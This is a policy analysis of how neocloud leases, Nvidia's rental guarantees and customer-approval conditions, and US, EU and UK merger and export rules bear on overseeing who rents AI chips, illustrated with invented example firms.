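Finding out who controls a leased data center may require the legal power to compel disclosure. Hut 8 has never named its tenant at Beacon Point, and the parties to Google's agreements at Lake Mariner and Barber Lake had to keep even the agreements' existence confidential. They may disclose what the law requires, but must notify one another first where the law allows. The public knows the terms because TeraWulf and Cipher are listed companies and had to file them. If a private operator bought a listed landlord, later leases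 might never become public, and if the landlord and tenant were parts of the same company, there might be no lease at all.

A merger does not necessarily simplify the legal structure either. At Lake Mariner, a company called Somerset owns the land and leases part of it to a TeraWulf subsidiary. That subsidiary subleases it to a company called Akela, which leases the data center to Fluidstack. Lenders like to keep a project's assets in a separate company, so a merger of TeraWulf and Fluidstack would probably leave most of this chain in place. An order would have to name the right company in the chain.

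Keeping the firms separate can also help a regulator check their reports. Suppose Kestrel reports that Orrery used half its cluster for three weeks, while the electricity bills that Millrace passes on show the building at nearly full load. Millrace has no obvious reason to falsify those bills, so officials have good grounds to question Kestrel. After a merger, one company would hold both sets of records and could alter them to match, so officials would have to get the figures from the electric utility. The same could happen without a merger if Kestrel took over the utility contract, as CoreWeave may do at Ellendale.

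## Nvidia's guarantees and its say over who may rent

Google's guarantees let it choose Fluidstack's customers only if Fluidstack defaults. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia offered to rent from some neoclouds any chips they could not rent to others. In return, it wanted the right to approve their customers from the start, according to people familiar with the deals.

### How the AI Compute Partnership works

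A small neocloud has to spend billions of dollars on chips and buildings before it has enough customers under contract to get a loan. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that lenders typically want one long-term customer to commit to the capacity. Nvidia wrote in its July announcement of the program that even long-term commitments from young AI companies had not been enough to secure financing.

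The program, which Mint calls the AI Compute Partnership in a report syndicated from the Wall Street Journal, uses Nvidia's credit instead.

1. The neocloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia earns its usual profit on the sale.
2. Nvidia signs a take-or-pay contract, typically for six years, to rent part of the site's capacity.
3. The neocloud shows that contract to lenders, who can now count on Nvidia's payments. Nvidia does not lend any money itself.
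4. The neocloud looks for other customers. When it finds one that pays more, it can stop serving Nvidia and rent the chips to that customer, which reduces Nvidia's commitment.
5. Nvidia takes half of whatever the neocloud earns above a base hourly rate, which covers the chips' depreciation, the data center and the staff.

Suppose Kestrel, the invented neocloud, puts 10,000 GB300 chips into the program at a base rate of $3 per chip per hour, while customers will pay $4. Suppose also that Nvidia pays the base rate for any chips it has to rent. Both prices are invented.

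| Each hour | Customers pay | Nvidia pays in rent | Nvidia's share | Kestrel keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers rent all 10,000 chips | $40,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Customers rent 6,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 |
| Customers rent none | $0 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

Kestrel always keeps at least $30,000 an hour, enough to cover its costs, and that floor is what its lenders care about. In exchange, it gives up half of any price increase. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that rental rates for the B300, a chip of the same generation, have risen more than 60 percent since its introduction. If Kestrel's price rose 60 percent from $3, Nvidia's half of the increase would be about $79 million a year.

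Nvidia's risk is harder to judge. Kress put Nvidia's revenue at about $25 billion per gigawatt for this generation of chips, so Kestrel's 20 MW order would be worth about $500 million, or $375 million in gross profit at Nvidia's 75 percent margin. If Nvidia had to rent a quarter of the chips for all six years and had no use for them, it would pay out about $394 million, more than its gross profit on the sale. Nvidia may well have a use for them, since it already rents computing for its own research. But it would have to pay most when demand for computing was weak and it was selling fewer chips.

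### What the totals include

In its August filing, Nvidia (2026) put its commitments under these agreements at $36 billion as of July 26. The first payments fall due in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, so the commitments remain untested.

Nvidia named two neoclouds when it announced the program. Sharon AI, an Australian company, was to install up to 40,000 chips, and Firmus up to 170,000 at a campus on the Indonesian island of Batam. If the $36 billion covered all 210,000 chips for six years, Nvidia would be promising about $3.26 per chip-hour, in line with the "few dollars" Mint gives as the usual price. If it covered only a third of them, the rate would be nearly $10. So either the promises cover most of these two projects or Nvidia has signed other neoclouds.

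The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, published in October, gives a much larger total and compares Nvidia to a central bank. Nvidia's August filing suggests how the total could be that high.

| Commitment | Amount | Who relies on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promises to rent neoclouds' capacity | $36 billion | Neoclouds and their lenders |
| Data center leases that Nvidia expects to hand to others | $20 billion | The landlords, and whoever takes over the leases |
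| Guarantees of neoclouds' rent | $3.5 billion | The neoclouds' landlords |
| Guarantees for a campus in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | OpenAI and the site's developer, SB Energy |
| Total | $164.5 billion | |

Nvidia's stakes in neoclouds could account for the rest. But almost two-thirds of the $164.5 billion supports OpenAI, which is mainly an AI developer. Without the Ohio campus, Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds and their landlords come to about $60 billion.

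The $20 billion of leases is close to the $19.6 billion of rent at Beacon Point, and both run for about 15 years. That makes it more likely that Nvidia, not Lambda, signed the Beacon Point lease. If Nvidia transfers the lease, it will lose its rights as leaseholder unless it keeps some by contract.

Observer reports that by the end of October, Nvidia's promises to neoclouds had fallen from their August level to $32 billion, while its maximum exposure on guarantees had risen to $118 billion, or about $13 billion excluding Ohio. Nvidia had not paid out on any guarantee.

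Nvidia's equity stakes are harder to add up. Fortune (2025) reports that in November 2025 Nvidia held $3.3 billion of CoreWeave's shares and $177 million of Applied Digital's. It has also invested in Nebius, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026), and agreed to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN. By July 2026 its holdings in listed and private companies were worth about $95 billion, but much of that is in AI developers, and Nvidia's filing does not list the neoclouds separately.

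Smaller neoclouds get less of this money. Martin (2026), in *Before Sale to Softcat, GDT Tapped Into Nvidia-Fueled Neocloud Gold Rush*, interviewed an executive at GDT, which supplies equipment to roughly 20 neoclouds. Nvidia owned shares in about a quarter of them. None had a guarantee or a revenue-sharing deal, though a couple were in early talks. The executive said many struggled to get financing despite demand for their computing.

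### Approved customers, and several small ones

Mint reports that Nvidia told some neoclouds they could rent the chips only to customers it had approved. Nvidia also preferred that they spread the capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than lease it all to one large customer. Some of the neoclouds resisted, arguing that they should choose their own customers.

An insurer would have reasons to ask for much the same thing. Suppose Kestrel could fill 70 percent of its chips at $4 an hour or all of them at $3.60. Without the guarantee it would earn $28,000 an hour at the higher price and $36,000 at the lower, so it would cut its price. With the guarantee it would keep $33,500 at the higher price and $33,000 at the lower, so it would leave 3,000 chips to Nvidia. Nvidia would then pay $9,000 an hour for chips that Kestrel could have rented to someone else, so it needs some say over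 how Kestrel sells.

Having several customers also makes a large payout less likely. If one customer rents the whole cluster and has a 10 percent chance of failing, Nvidia has a 10 percent chance of having to rent all of it. If eight customers rent equal parts and each has the same chance of failing independently, the chance that half or more of the cluster empties is about 0.5 percent. But startups tend to fail together when funding becomes scarce, so the benefit is smaller than this suggests.

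Nvidia also has a commercial reason to prefer small customers. The largest buyers of computing, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, are designing their own chips. Kress described the rest of the market as customers "with no interest in designing their own custom silicon". The analyst Daniel Newman, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*, gives a similar reason for calling neoclouds Nvidia's biggest sustained bet. A neocloud that rents mostly to startups is likely to keep buying from Nvidia, while one that depends on OpenAI could lose its main customer to OpenAI's own chips.

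Nvidia does not apply this preference everywhere. Its largest guarantee, in Ohio, is for a single customer. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that OpenAI would take all 8 GW planned there and that Nvidia would be the exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment. Nvidia's condition there restricts the choice of chips rather than the choice of tenant, so with limited exceptions OpenAI cannot fill the site with AMD's chips or its own.

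### The pause, and the terms since then

By late August, less than two months after announcing the program, Nvidia had paused some of the deals. Mint's sources did not know exactly why. They said some Nvidia employees had warned current and potential customers that the program might attract antitrust scrutiny, and that there was concern about how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business. The antitrust worry was reasonable, because the Justice Department is investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq.

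Nvidia replied that the model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treats this as a denial, but notes that it confirms only that the program still exists and is changing. Nvidia could have paused several deals without ending the program, so the statement and the report can both be true.

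The statement also did not address Nvidia's approval of customers. The terms in Nvidia's August filing let the neocloud unilaterally stop serving Nvidia and sell to someone else, and they do not mention approval. However, the filing makes Nvidia's revenue share depend on "certain criteria" that it does not define. Nvidia may have dropped the approval condition when neoclouds objected, or the condition may remain in unpublished contracts.

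Nvidia has continued to work with the first partners. In September Nvidia (2026) announced that Firmus, Sharon AI, IREN and several data center companies would build up to 2 GW in Australia by 2027. Sharon AI describes its deal as a six-year collaboration on 72 MW. NDTV Profit's *What Are AI Neoclouds* reports that Sharon AI also has a five-year, $1.32 billion contract with an undisclosed AI lab. If that lab is using chips from the program, Nvidia's preference for several smaller customers was not a firm rule.

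The fall in Nvidia's commitments from $36 billion to $32 billion is consistent with either explanation. Commitments shrink as neoclouds find customers, which would be a success, but the total would have grown if Nvidia had kept signing large deals at its pre-pause pace.

Nvidia tightened its terms in November, after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive and Colette Kress took over temporarily. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) reports that she put suppliers ahead of neoclouds, and that future help would focus on sites, power and buildings. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* reports that some guarantees would lapse if projects ran late or failed to raise other money.

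In NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'*, Kress also says that Nvidia will want to know whether customers without strong credit ratings have "solid offtake", meaning buyers lined up for their computing. That would undo much of the July program, which Nvidia designed for neoclouds that did not yet have such buyers. The easiest way to show solid offtake is to sign one large customer, which Nvidia had discouraged. Nvidia brought Huang back six days after Kress spoke, so her conditions may not last.

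### A chokepoint or a gatekeeper

The program keeps small neoclouds in business, which slows consolidation as measured by the number of operators. The effect has been modest so far. The Sharon AI and Firmus projects total 432 MW, most of it not due until 2027 or 2028, whereas Kress expected neoclouds to have 8 GW installed by the end of 2026.

A larger program with approval rights would make the number of operators a misleading measure of competition. If ten neoclouds each have a tenth of a market, the concentration index is 1,000. If Nvidia can veto customers at six of them, and those six are counted as one firm, the index is 4,000. The higher figure overstates the loss of competition, because the six would still compete on price and service for the customers Nvidia approved. But a customer Nvidia rejected could not rent from any of the six.

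The same veto could help a regulator. Sanctioned buyers look for a careless neocloud like Tern, from the earlier example, and a firm like that would need Nvidia's credit. With no other lender, a small firm could not refuse Nvidia's terms as CoreWeave could, since CoreWeave can raise billions from its own customers. Nvidia's conditions would therefore apply mostly to the firms that officials find hardest to supervise.

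Nvidia might also notice a customer that splits its work among neoclouds. If it approves customers at eight neoclouds that all rent to one company, it sees the same name eight times. It presumably also needs to know how many hours each neocloud sold, and at what price, to calculate its half of the extra revenue. This information comes close to the shared records that Egan and Heim wanted providers to keep, and the neoclouds would not have to show one another their customer lists.

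As a guarantor and chip seller, though, Nvidia would want to know whether a customer will pay and keep buying its chips. It would have little reason to ask who ultimately owns the customer or how large a model the customer is training. A front company with plenty of cash might pass Nvidia's review more easily than an honest startup.

Orrery, the AI lab that needs 100 MW at one site, would do badly under Nvidia's preference for several smaller customers. The table assumes, as before, that each of six neoclouds has a one-in-three chance of having that much capacity free.

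| Market | No offer | One offer | Two or more offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six separate neoclouds | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| The six merge into three | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Six neoclouds, but three may not give one customer that much | 30% | 44% | 26% |

The mergers don't change Orrery's chance of finding nothing to rent, but Nvidia's conditions, applied to three of the six neoclouds, more than triple it. Orrery might never learn why those three turned it down.

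The program would help a startup that needs 5 MW, because a neocloud might otherwise have leased its whole site to one large lab to satisfy its lenders. Nvidia's preference therefore makes it more of a private gatekeeper for large developers than for small ones. Large developers can more easily go elsewhere, and Nvidia is helping the largest of them in Ohio.

The same preference makes Nvidia less useful as a chokepoint for overseeing large training runs. If officials ordered neoclouds to report any customer with more than 10,000 chips, a 40,000-chip site would have to file a report if it had one customer, but not if it had eight with 5,000 chips each. Spreading out the capacity keeps the largest runs out of these data centers and moves them to hyperscalers or to sites like the one in Ohio. The data centers are left with many modest-sized customers, and the main question is who they are. Nvidia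 could answer that only if it checked customers' identities as carefully as their credit.

Even without guarantees, Nvidia decides which neoclouds get scarce chips, and Kress expects the scarcity to last until at least early 2028. Nvidia owns shares in several neoclouds, though Kress calls it a "neutral partner" to all of them because it does not own a cloud. The approval condition, if it survives, would also give Nvidia a say over who their customers are.

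Governments already influence neoclouds by restricting their chip supply. Hindustan Times reports that the US Commerce Department is cracking down on chip shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies can get access to the chips. Firmus's Batam campus is in the region, and an export restriction could stop its chips from arriving regardless of what Nvidia had promised to rent. Officials can enforce such a rule against any seller, but they could not rely on Nvidia's private conditions in the same way, because Nvidia changed course within five months. It asked neoclouds to spread their capacity among small customers, paused some of the deals, and then told neoclouds to line up solid buyers first.

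## What regulators can do about mergers, leases and cloud customers

Nvidia can change its conditions at any time, so officials who want to know who rents AI chips need their own powers. As of December 2026, the US government has well-established powers over mergers and chip sales, but very little power over neoclouds' everyday business.

### Merger review

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large acquisitions to the FTC and the Justice Department (DOJ) before they close. Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026) gives the minimum deal size as $133.9 million, with a higher threshold of $535.5 million for certain deals between smaller companies. Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026) explains that the parties wait 30 days after filing. Either agency can extend the wait during that period by making a "second request"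 for documents.

The HSR Act only gives the agencies notice of deals. Section 7 of the Clayton Act sets the legal test, forbidding acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Section 7 has no minimum deal size, and WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) notes that the agencies can challenge deals that nobody had to report.

CoreWeave and Core Scientific's antitrust waiting period ended well before shareholders voted down the merger. The companies filed on July 25, 2025, and the period expired on August 25, according to MLex's *CoreWeave, Core Scientific HSR waiting period expired Aug. 25* (2025). This was the ordinary 30-day wait, extended to Monday because the thirtieth day was a Sunday, and neither agency seems to have made a second request. The agencies can still sue after a waiting period ends, so its expiry does not amount to approval.

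Most deals get through as easily. In the fiscal year that included CoreWeave's filing, the agencies made 41 second requests for about 2,000 deals, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*. Only four of those requests were for deals of $300 million or less, so the agencies would rarely look closely at a merger of two small neoclouds, even if the parties had to report it.

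Many mergers in this sector would not have to be reported to regulators. The two recent deals that may have removed an operator, Voltage Park's purchase of TensorDock and Submer's of Radian Arc, had undisclosed prices and may well have been below the reporting threshold. Hut 8's $140 million bid for Poolin's two Texas sites was just above it. If the two backup bidders had each bought one site instead, neither purchase would have been large enough to report.

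Premerger reports have also become less informative. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer form on which merging companies had to describe any supply relationship between them. CoreWeave and Core Scientific presumably had to describe their leases on it. A federal court struck down the form a year later, and the agencies went back to the previous one, according to the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). Companies may still use the longer form, but a neocloud that buys its landlord no longer has to. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reports that the government's appeal is on hold until December 31 and that the agencies will probably propose a new rule.

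If an agency tried to stop a neocloud merger, the outcome would depend mostly on how it defined the market. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points to a concentration index and leaves it above 1,800. CoreWeave could buy any other neocloud without coming near those thresholds in the market for all AI chips, but in the narrower market for 100 MW blocks, almost any merger between two sellers would exceed them. A court would have to decide whether Orrery, the invented AI lab, could realistically turn to a hyperscaler instead.

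Merger review also ends once the agencies have finished with a deal, so it gives them no ongoing information about a neocloud's customers. Mondaq reports that the agencies have become more willing to settle. A settlement could require a merged neocloud to keep serving its rivals' customers, because that would protect competition, but it could hardly require the company to report large training runs, which have nothing to do with competition.

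### Leases and guarantees

Section 7 covers the purchase of "any part of the assets" of another company, and a court has counted a lease as a purchase. In 1982 the corn syrup maker Archer-Daniels-Midland took a long lease on two plants owned by the food company Nabisco, and the government sued three months later. In *United States v. Archer-Daniels-Midland Co*, Judge Vietor (1984) ruled that the lease was an "acquisition" and granted the government partial summary judgment on that question.

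The reasoning could apply to data centers. A hall that CoreWeave leases for 15 years is as unavailable to other neoclouds as one it owns, and Nvidia's lease at Beacon Point could last 30 years with renewals. But the government would still have to show that a particular lease harmed competition, which takes a long time. In 1989 the corn syrup companies were asking the Supreme Court to consider whether sugar and corn syrup belonged in the same market, according to a DOJ filing. The case was still in court nine years after the companies signed the lease (Vietor 1991, *United States v. Archer-Daniels-Midland Co*). No US authority seems to have challenged a data center lease in this way.

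The agencies also may not learn when a site changes owners, because the HSR rules exempt some real estate. In December 2023, lawyers asked FTC staff about a joint venture that would hold two data centers under construction. The lawyers thought the sites were exempt as "unproductive real property" if they were not yet ready for use and had earned less than $5 million in the previous 36 months. An FTC attorney agreed that the building and its land were exempt, but told the lawyers to value the lease and any equipment separately (Shaffer, 2023, *Investment Rental Property Exemption*).

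Suppose Kestrel, the hypothetical neocloud, pays $300 million for a half-built hall that already has a tenant. If the land and building account for $200 million and the lease and equipment for $100 million, only the $100 million counts toward the reporting threshold, so Kestrel doesn't have to report the purchase. A working crypto mine is harder to exempt because it has revenue. In another inquiry published by the FTC, lawyers acknowledged that FTC staff generally did not apply a separate exemption for rental property to data centers.

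In March 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to drop the real estate exemptions, and whether to reconsider a similar one for real estate investment trusts, which own many large data centers. *Preserving HSR Real Estate Transaction Exemptions* (2026), from the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobbying group, argues for keeping the first group on the grounds that real estate markets are local and fragmented and exempted deals are unlikely to harm competition. That description fits offices and apartment blocks but not powered land for AI, where tenants such as CoreWeave choose among sites in several states and pay mainly for the grid connection.

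Guarantees are harder for the agencies to reach. WilmerHale describes HSR as covering acquisitions of assets, voting shares, and stakes in unincorporated firms that confer control. A guarantee of another company's rent is none of these, so Google could give Fluidstack's landlords $5.9 billion of guarantees without reporting them as acquisitions. For deferred rights such as Google's warrants, the FTC's request for comment warns that the agencies may see a deal only when the holder converts its securities into voting shares, by which time the competitor may already be gone.

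Even if Fluidstack defaulted and Google became part owner of a site, Google might not have to make an HSR filing. Under HSR rules, controlling an unincorporated company means having a right to at least half its profits or assets, and Google ended up with a quarter in the earlier example of a default.

The agencies are also considering limits on the exemption for investors who buy shares "solely for the purpose of investment". They may state that the exemption does not apply to an investor who uses its shares to influence a company's prices, quality or output. That could matter for Nvidia's stakes in neoclouds, but it would not affect Nvidia's promises to rent capacity, which reportedly gave it a say over the neoclouds' customers.

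Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids contracts that unreasonably restrain trade, applies more naturally to a condition of that kind. The government also invoked it in the corn syrup case, and it applies even without an acquisition. But nobody has to report such contracts in advance, so officials depend on complaints, and a neocloud that relies on Nvidia for chips has good reason not to complain.

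### Nvidia, Groq and Hugging Face

The DOJ's inquiry into Nvidia and Groq will show how far merger law applies to deals in which no company is bought. The Indian Express reports that the department opened the inquiry shortly after the companies announced their deal in December 2025, and has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The department may fine Nvidia, but would probably not require the companies to undo the deal.

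Nvidia has a strong defense on paper. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that antitrust law usually focuses on changes of control, and a nonexclusive license doesn't transfer control.

The price is harder to explain, because Nvidia agreed to pay more than twice the $7 billion at which investors last valued Groq, without buying the company. Mogin Law gives estimates of $17 billion and $20 billion for the license and the people who came with it. It also describes David T. Wong's argument in the Yale Law Journal that skilled people and know-how are assets, so moving them to a rival can fall under section 7 even if the startup remains independent.

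The corn syrup ruling helps Wong a little, since the judge looked past the form of the deal. But Nabisco could no longer use the plants it had leased out, while Groq can still use the technology it licensed. A data center lease is closer to the corn syrup case than the Groq deal is. If the government wins against Nvidia on Wong's theory, it should find long leases easier to challenge. If it loses, the corn syrup ruling on leases would still stand.

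A fine would probably do little to discourage similar deals. In November 2026 two medical device companies agreed to pay a combined $12 million, which National Law Review calls the largest penalty ever for failing to make an HSR filing. The buyer, Edwards Lifesciences, had paid $115 million plus about $1.8 million in milestone payments for a startup, below the $119.5 million reporting threshold. It had also committed to invest $25 million in the seller's business, and the government argued that part of this was payment for the startup. The companies deny breaking the law.

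That case is a useful warning for an industry in which a single deal may combine a purchase, an investment and a lease. But $12 million is less than a tenth of 1 percent of what Nvidia agreed to pay for Groq's license. Finding out about deals early is better protection. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency has become better at identifying such deals before they close.

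Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is an ordinary acquisition, but DOJ officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to close the purchase in the first half of 2027 and says Hugging Face will keep working with a range of chip and cloud companies.

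The same officials have asked about Nvidia's investments and sales practices, and whether it has pressured customers. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* adds that they have looked into whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Neoclouds buy chips from Nvidia, so if it did allocate them this way, a neocloud that preferred another firm's networking equipment would have fewer GPUs to rent out.

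The inquiry into Nvidia's sales practices comes closer than any other US inquiry to the question of who gets compute and on what terms. It began under President Biden and has produced no lawsuit. A court order against those practices would bind only Nvidia but affect nearly every neocloud. It would address favoritism in the chip supply but give officials no information about what the neoclouds' customers were doing.

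### Customer checks and remote access

A rule that the Commerce Department put forward in January 2024 is the closest the US government has come to adopting the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed. It would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

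The Commerce Department's proposed rule rested on two executive orders. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, and the reports on AI training came from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce had not finalized the rule by then and does not seem to have done so since. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so the department could presumably still revive the identity checks.

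A revived version would apply to every US neocloud, and a merger would reduce the number of companies it covered. It would also leave large gaps. It would not cover Orrery, an American lab, and it would miss a US front company unless Kestrel looked into who owned it. Commerce's authority comes from a law on foreign threats, so a rule covering domestic customers would probably need a new act of Congress.

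Regulation of remote access to chips has advanced further. Export controls traditionally applied to shipping chips, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to rented computing. The license requirement of November 2026 now applies to much of the same activity, but only when suppliers know that Chinese companies will get the access.

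The license requirement depends on what the seller knows. Suppose a chip seller ships 10,000 GPUs to Kestrel, and Kestrel later rents half of them to a company whose hidden owner is Chinese. The seller is in trouble only if it knew. It can protect itself by making Kestrel promise not to serve Chinese companies, and sellers have already begun to warn neoclouds about this. Kestrel's promise is only as reliable as its customer checks. The license requirement creates a reason to do those checks, but no general rule sets how thorough they must be.

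### The White House accord

The newest commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
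2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Their board committees should also have met to review compliance by the January date.

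No neocloud or former miner signed. None is among the guests named in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'* or Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella*, though both lists are partial. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended, but their companies are not among the six.

Among the accord's signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta rent large amounts of neocloud capacity, Google and Nvidia guarantee some of it, and SpaceX rents out its own. An auditor inside Anthropic could learn what it runs on Lambda's chips at Beacon Point by asking one company, while an official who started at the building would have to ask four. But the accord covers only the signatories' own models. Nothing in the published descriptions requires Nvidia to check who uses the chips it sells or guarantees, or SpaceX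 to check who rents its computers. A developer that has not signed can train on any neocloud without an audit.

The accord also creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, but IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the rules would apply to model developers, so mergers among neoclouds would not change how many companies were covered.

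### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU merger review depends mainly on the companies' revenue, so it is poorly suited to sites valued for their power supply. Nostrum, the Spanish developer that IREN bought, had plenty of grid capacity but presumably little revenue. In the United States, the price of such a deal could require the companies to report it, while the European Commission could review it only if a national authority referred it. WilmerHale reports that the outgoing head of the Commission's antitrust arm encouraged member states to refer deals like Nvidia's with Groq. Since a 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court, though, a country can refer only deals that it could review under its own law.

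The UK's CMA applies a broader test and can review a deal that gives one company only "material influence" over another, as it did with Microsoft and OpenAI. Most companies don't have to notify the CMA before they complete a deal. A guarantor with a veto over Kestrel's customers might meet that test, although the CMA didn't take the Microsoft case further.

The EU has a binding duty of a kind the United States lacks. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's revoked order. Reaching it takes roughly 6,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, which even a modest neocloud could supply. The duty falls on Orrery and not on Kestrel, so mergers between neoclouds don't affect it. It also relies on Orrery to count honestly, since Kestrel doesn't have to report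 its own figures.

### Fewer firms, or a duty on them

The table lists the main powers, with the January 2024 proposal for comparison.

| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Does a neocloud merger change the number bound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSR notification | The companies in a deal | A purchase above $133.9 million that no exemption covers | No |
| Clayton Act, section 7 | Any company that buys shares or assets, perhaps including by long lease | Likely harm to competition, at any size | No, but it can stop the merger |
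| Sherman Act, section 1 | The parties to a contract | An unreasonable restraint of trade | No |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Chip suppliers | Knowing that Chinese companies will get remote access to large amounts of computing | No |
| January 2024 customer checks (not in force) | US cloud providers, including neoclouds | A foreign customer | Yes, it falls |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies, none of them a neocloud | Signing | No |
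| EU AI Act | Developers of large models | 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training | No |

A merger between neoclouds would change the number of companies bound under only one rule, and that rule never took effect. Mergers would not create the legal duty that operators now lack. If neoclouds have no duty to report their largest customers, consolidating 200 of them into five would not produce more reports.

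Such a duty might not need to cover many companies in the first place. If it applied only to customers renting at least 10,000 chips, it would exempt any operator with fewer chips than that. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, that excludes neoclouds running less than about 20 MW. Most US neoclouds outside the ten to 15 that McKinsey counts as operating at meaningful scale would probably have nothing to file. Mergers among the small ones could increase the number of companies that have to file, since two neoclouds with 6,000 chips each would together be large enough to serve such a customer.

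A reporting rule with a high threshold would miss customers who split their work among small neoclouds, unless operators also had to share records. A rule that applied only to operators would also miss the power of lenders and guarantors to veto a neocloud's customers. To cover those vetoes, the law would have to require anyone who gains one to report it, much as companies now report acquisitions.

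Any of this would probably require Congress to act, at least for American customers. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and National Law Review expects them to use hearings and demands for information to press the antitrust agencies. A new duty on cloud companies would also need either enough votes to override a veto or the signature of the president, who has said that AI firms should police themselves.
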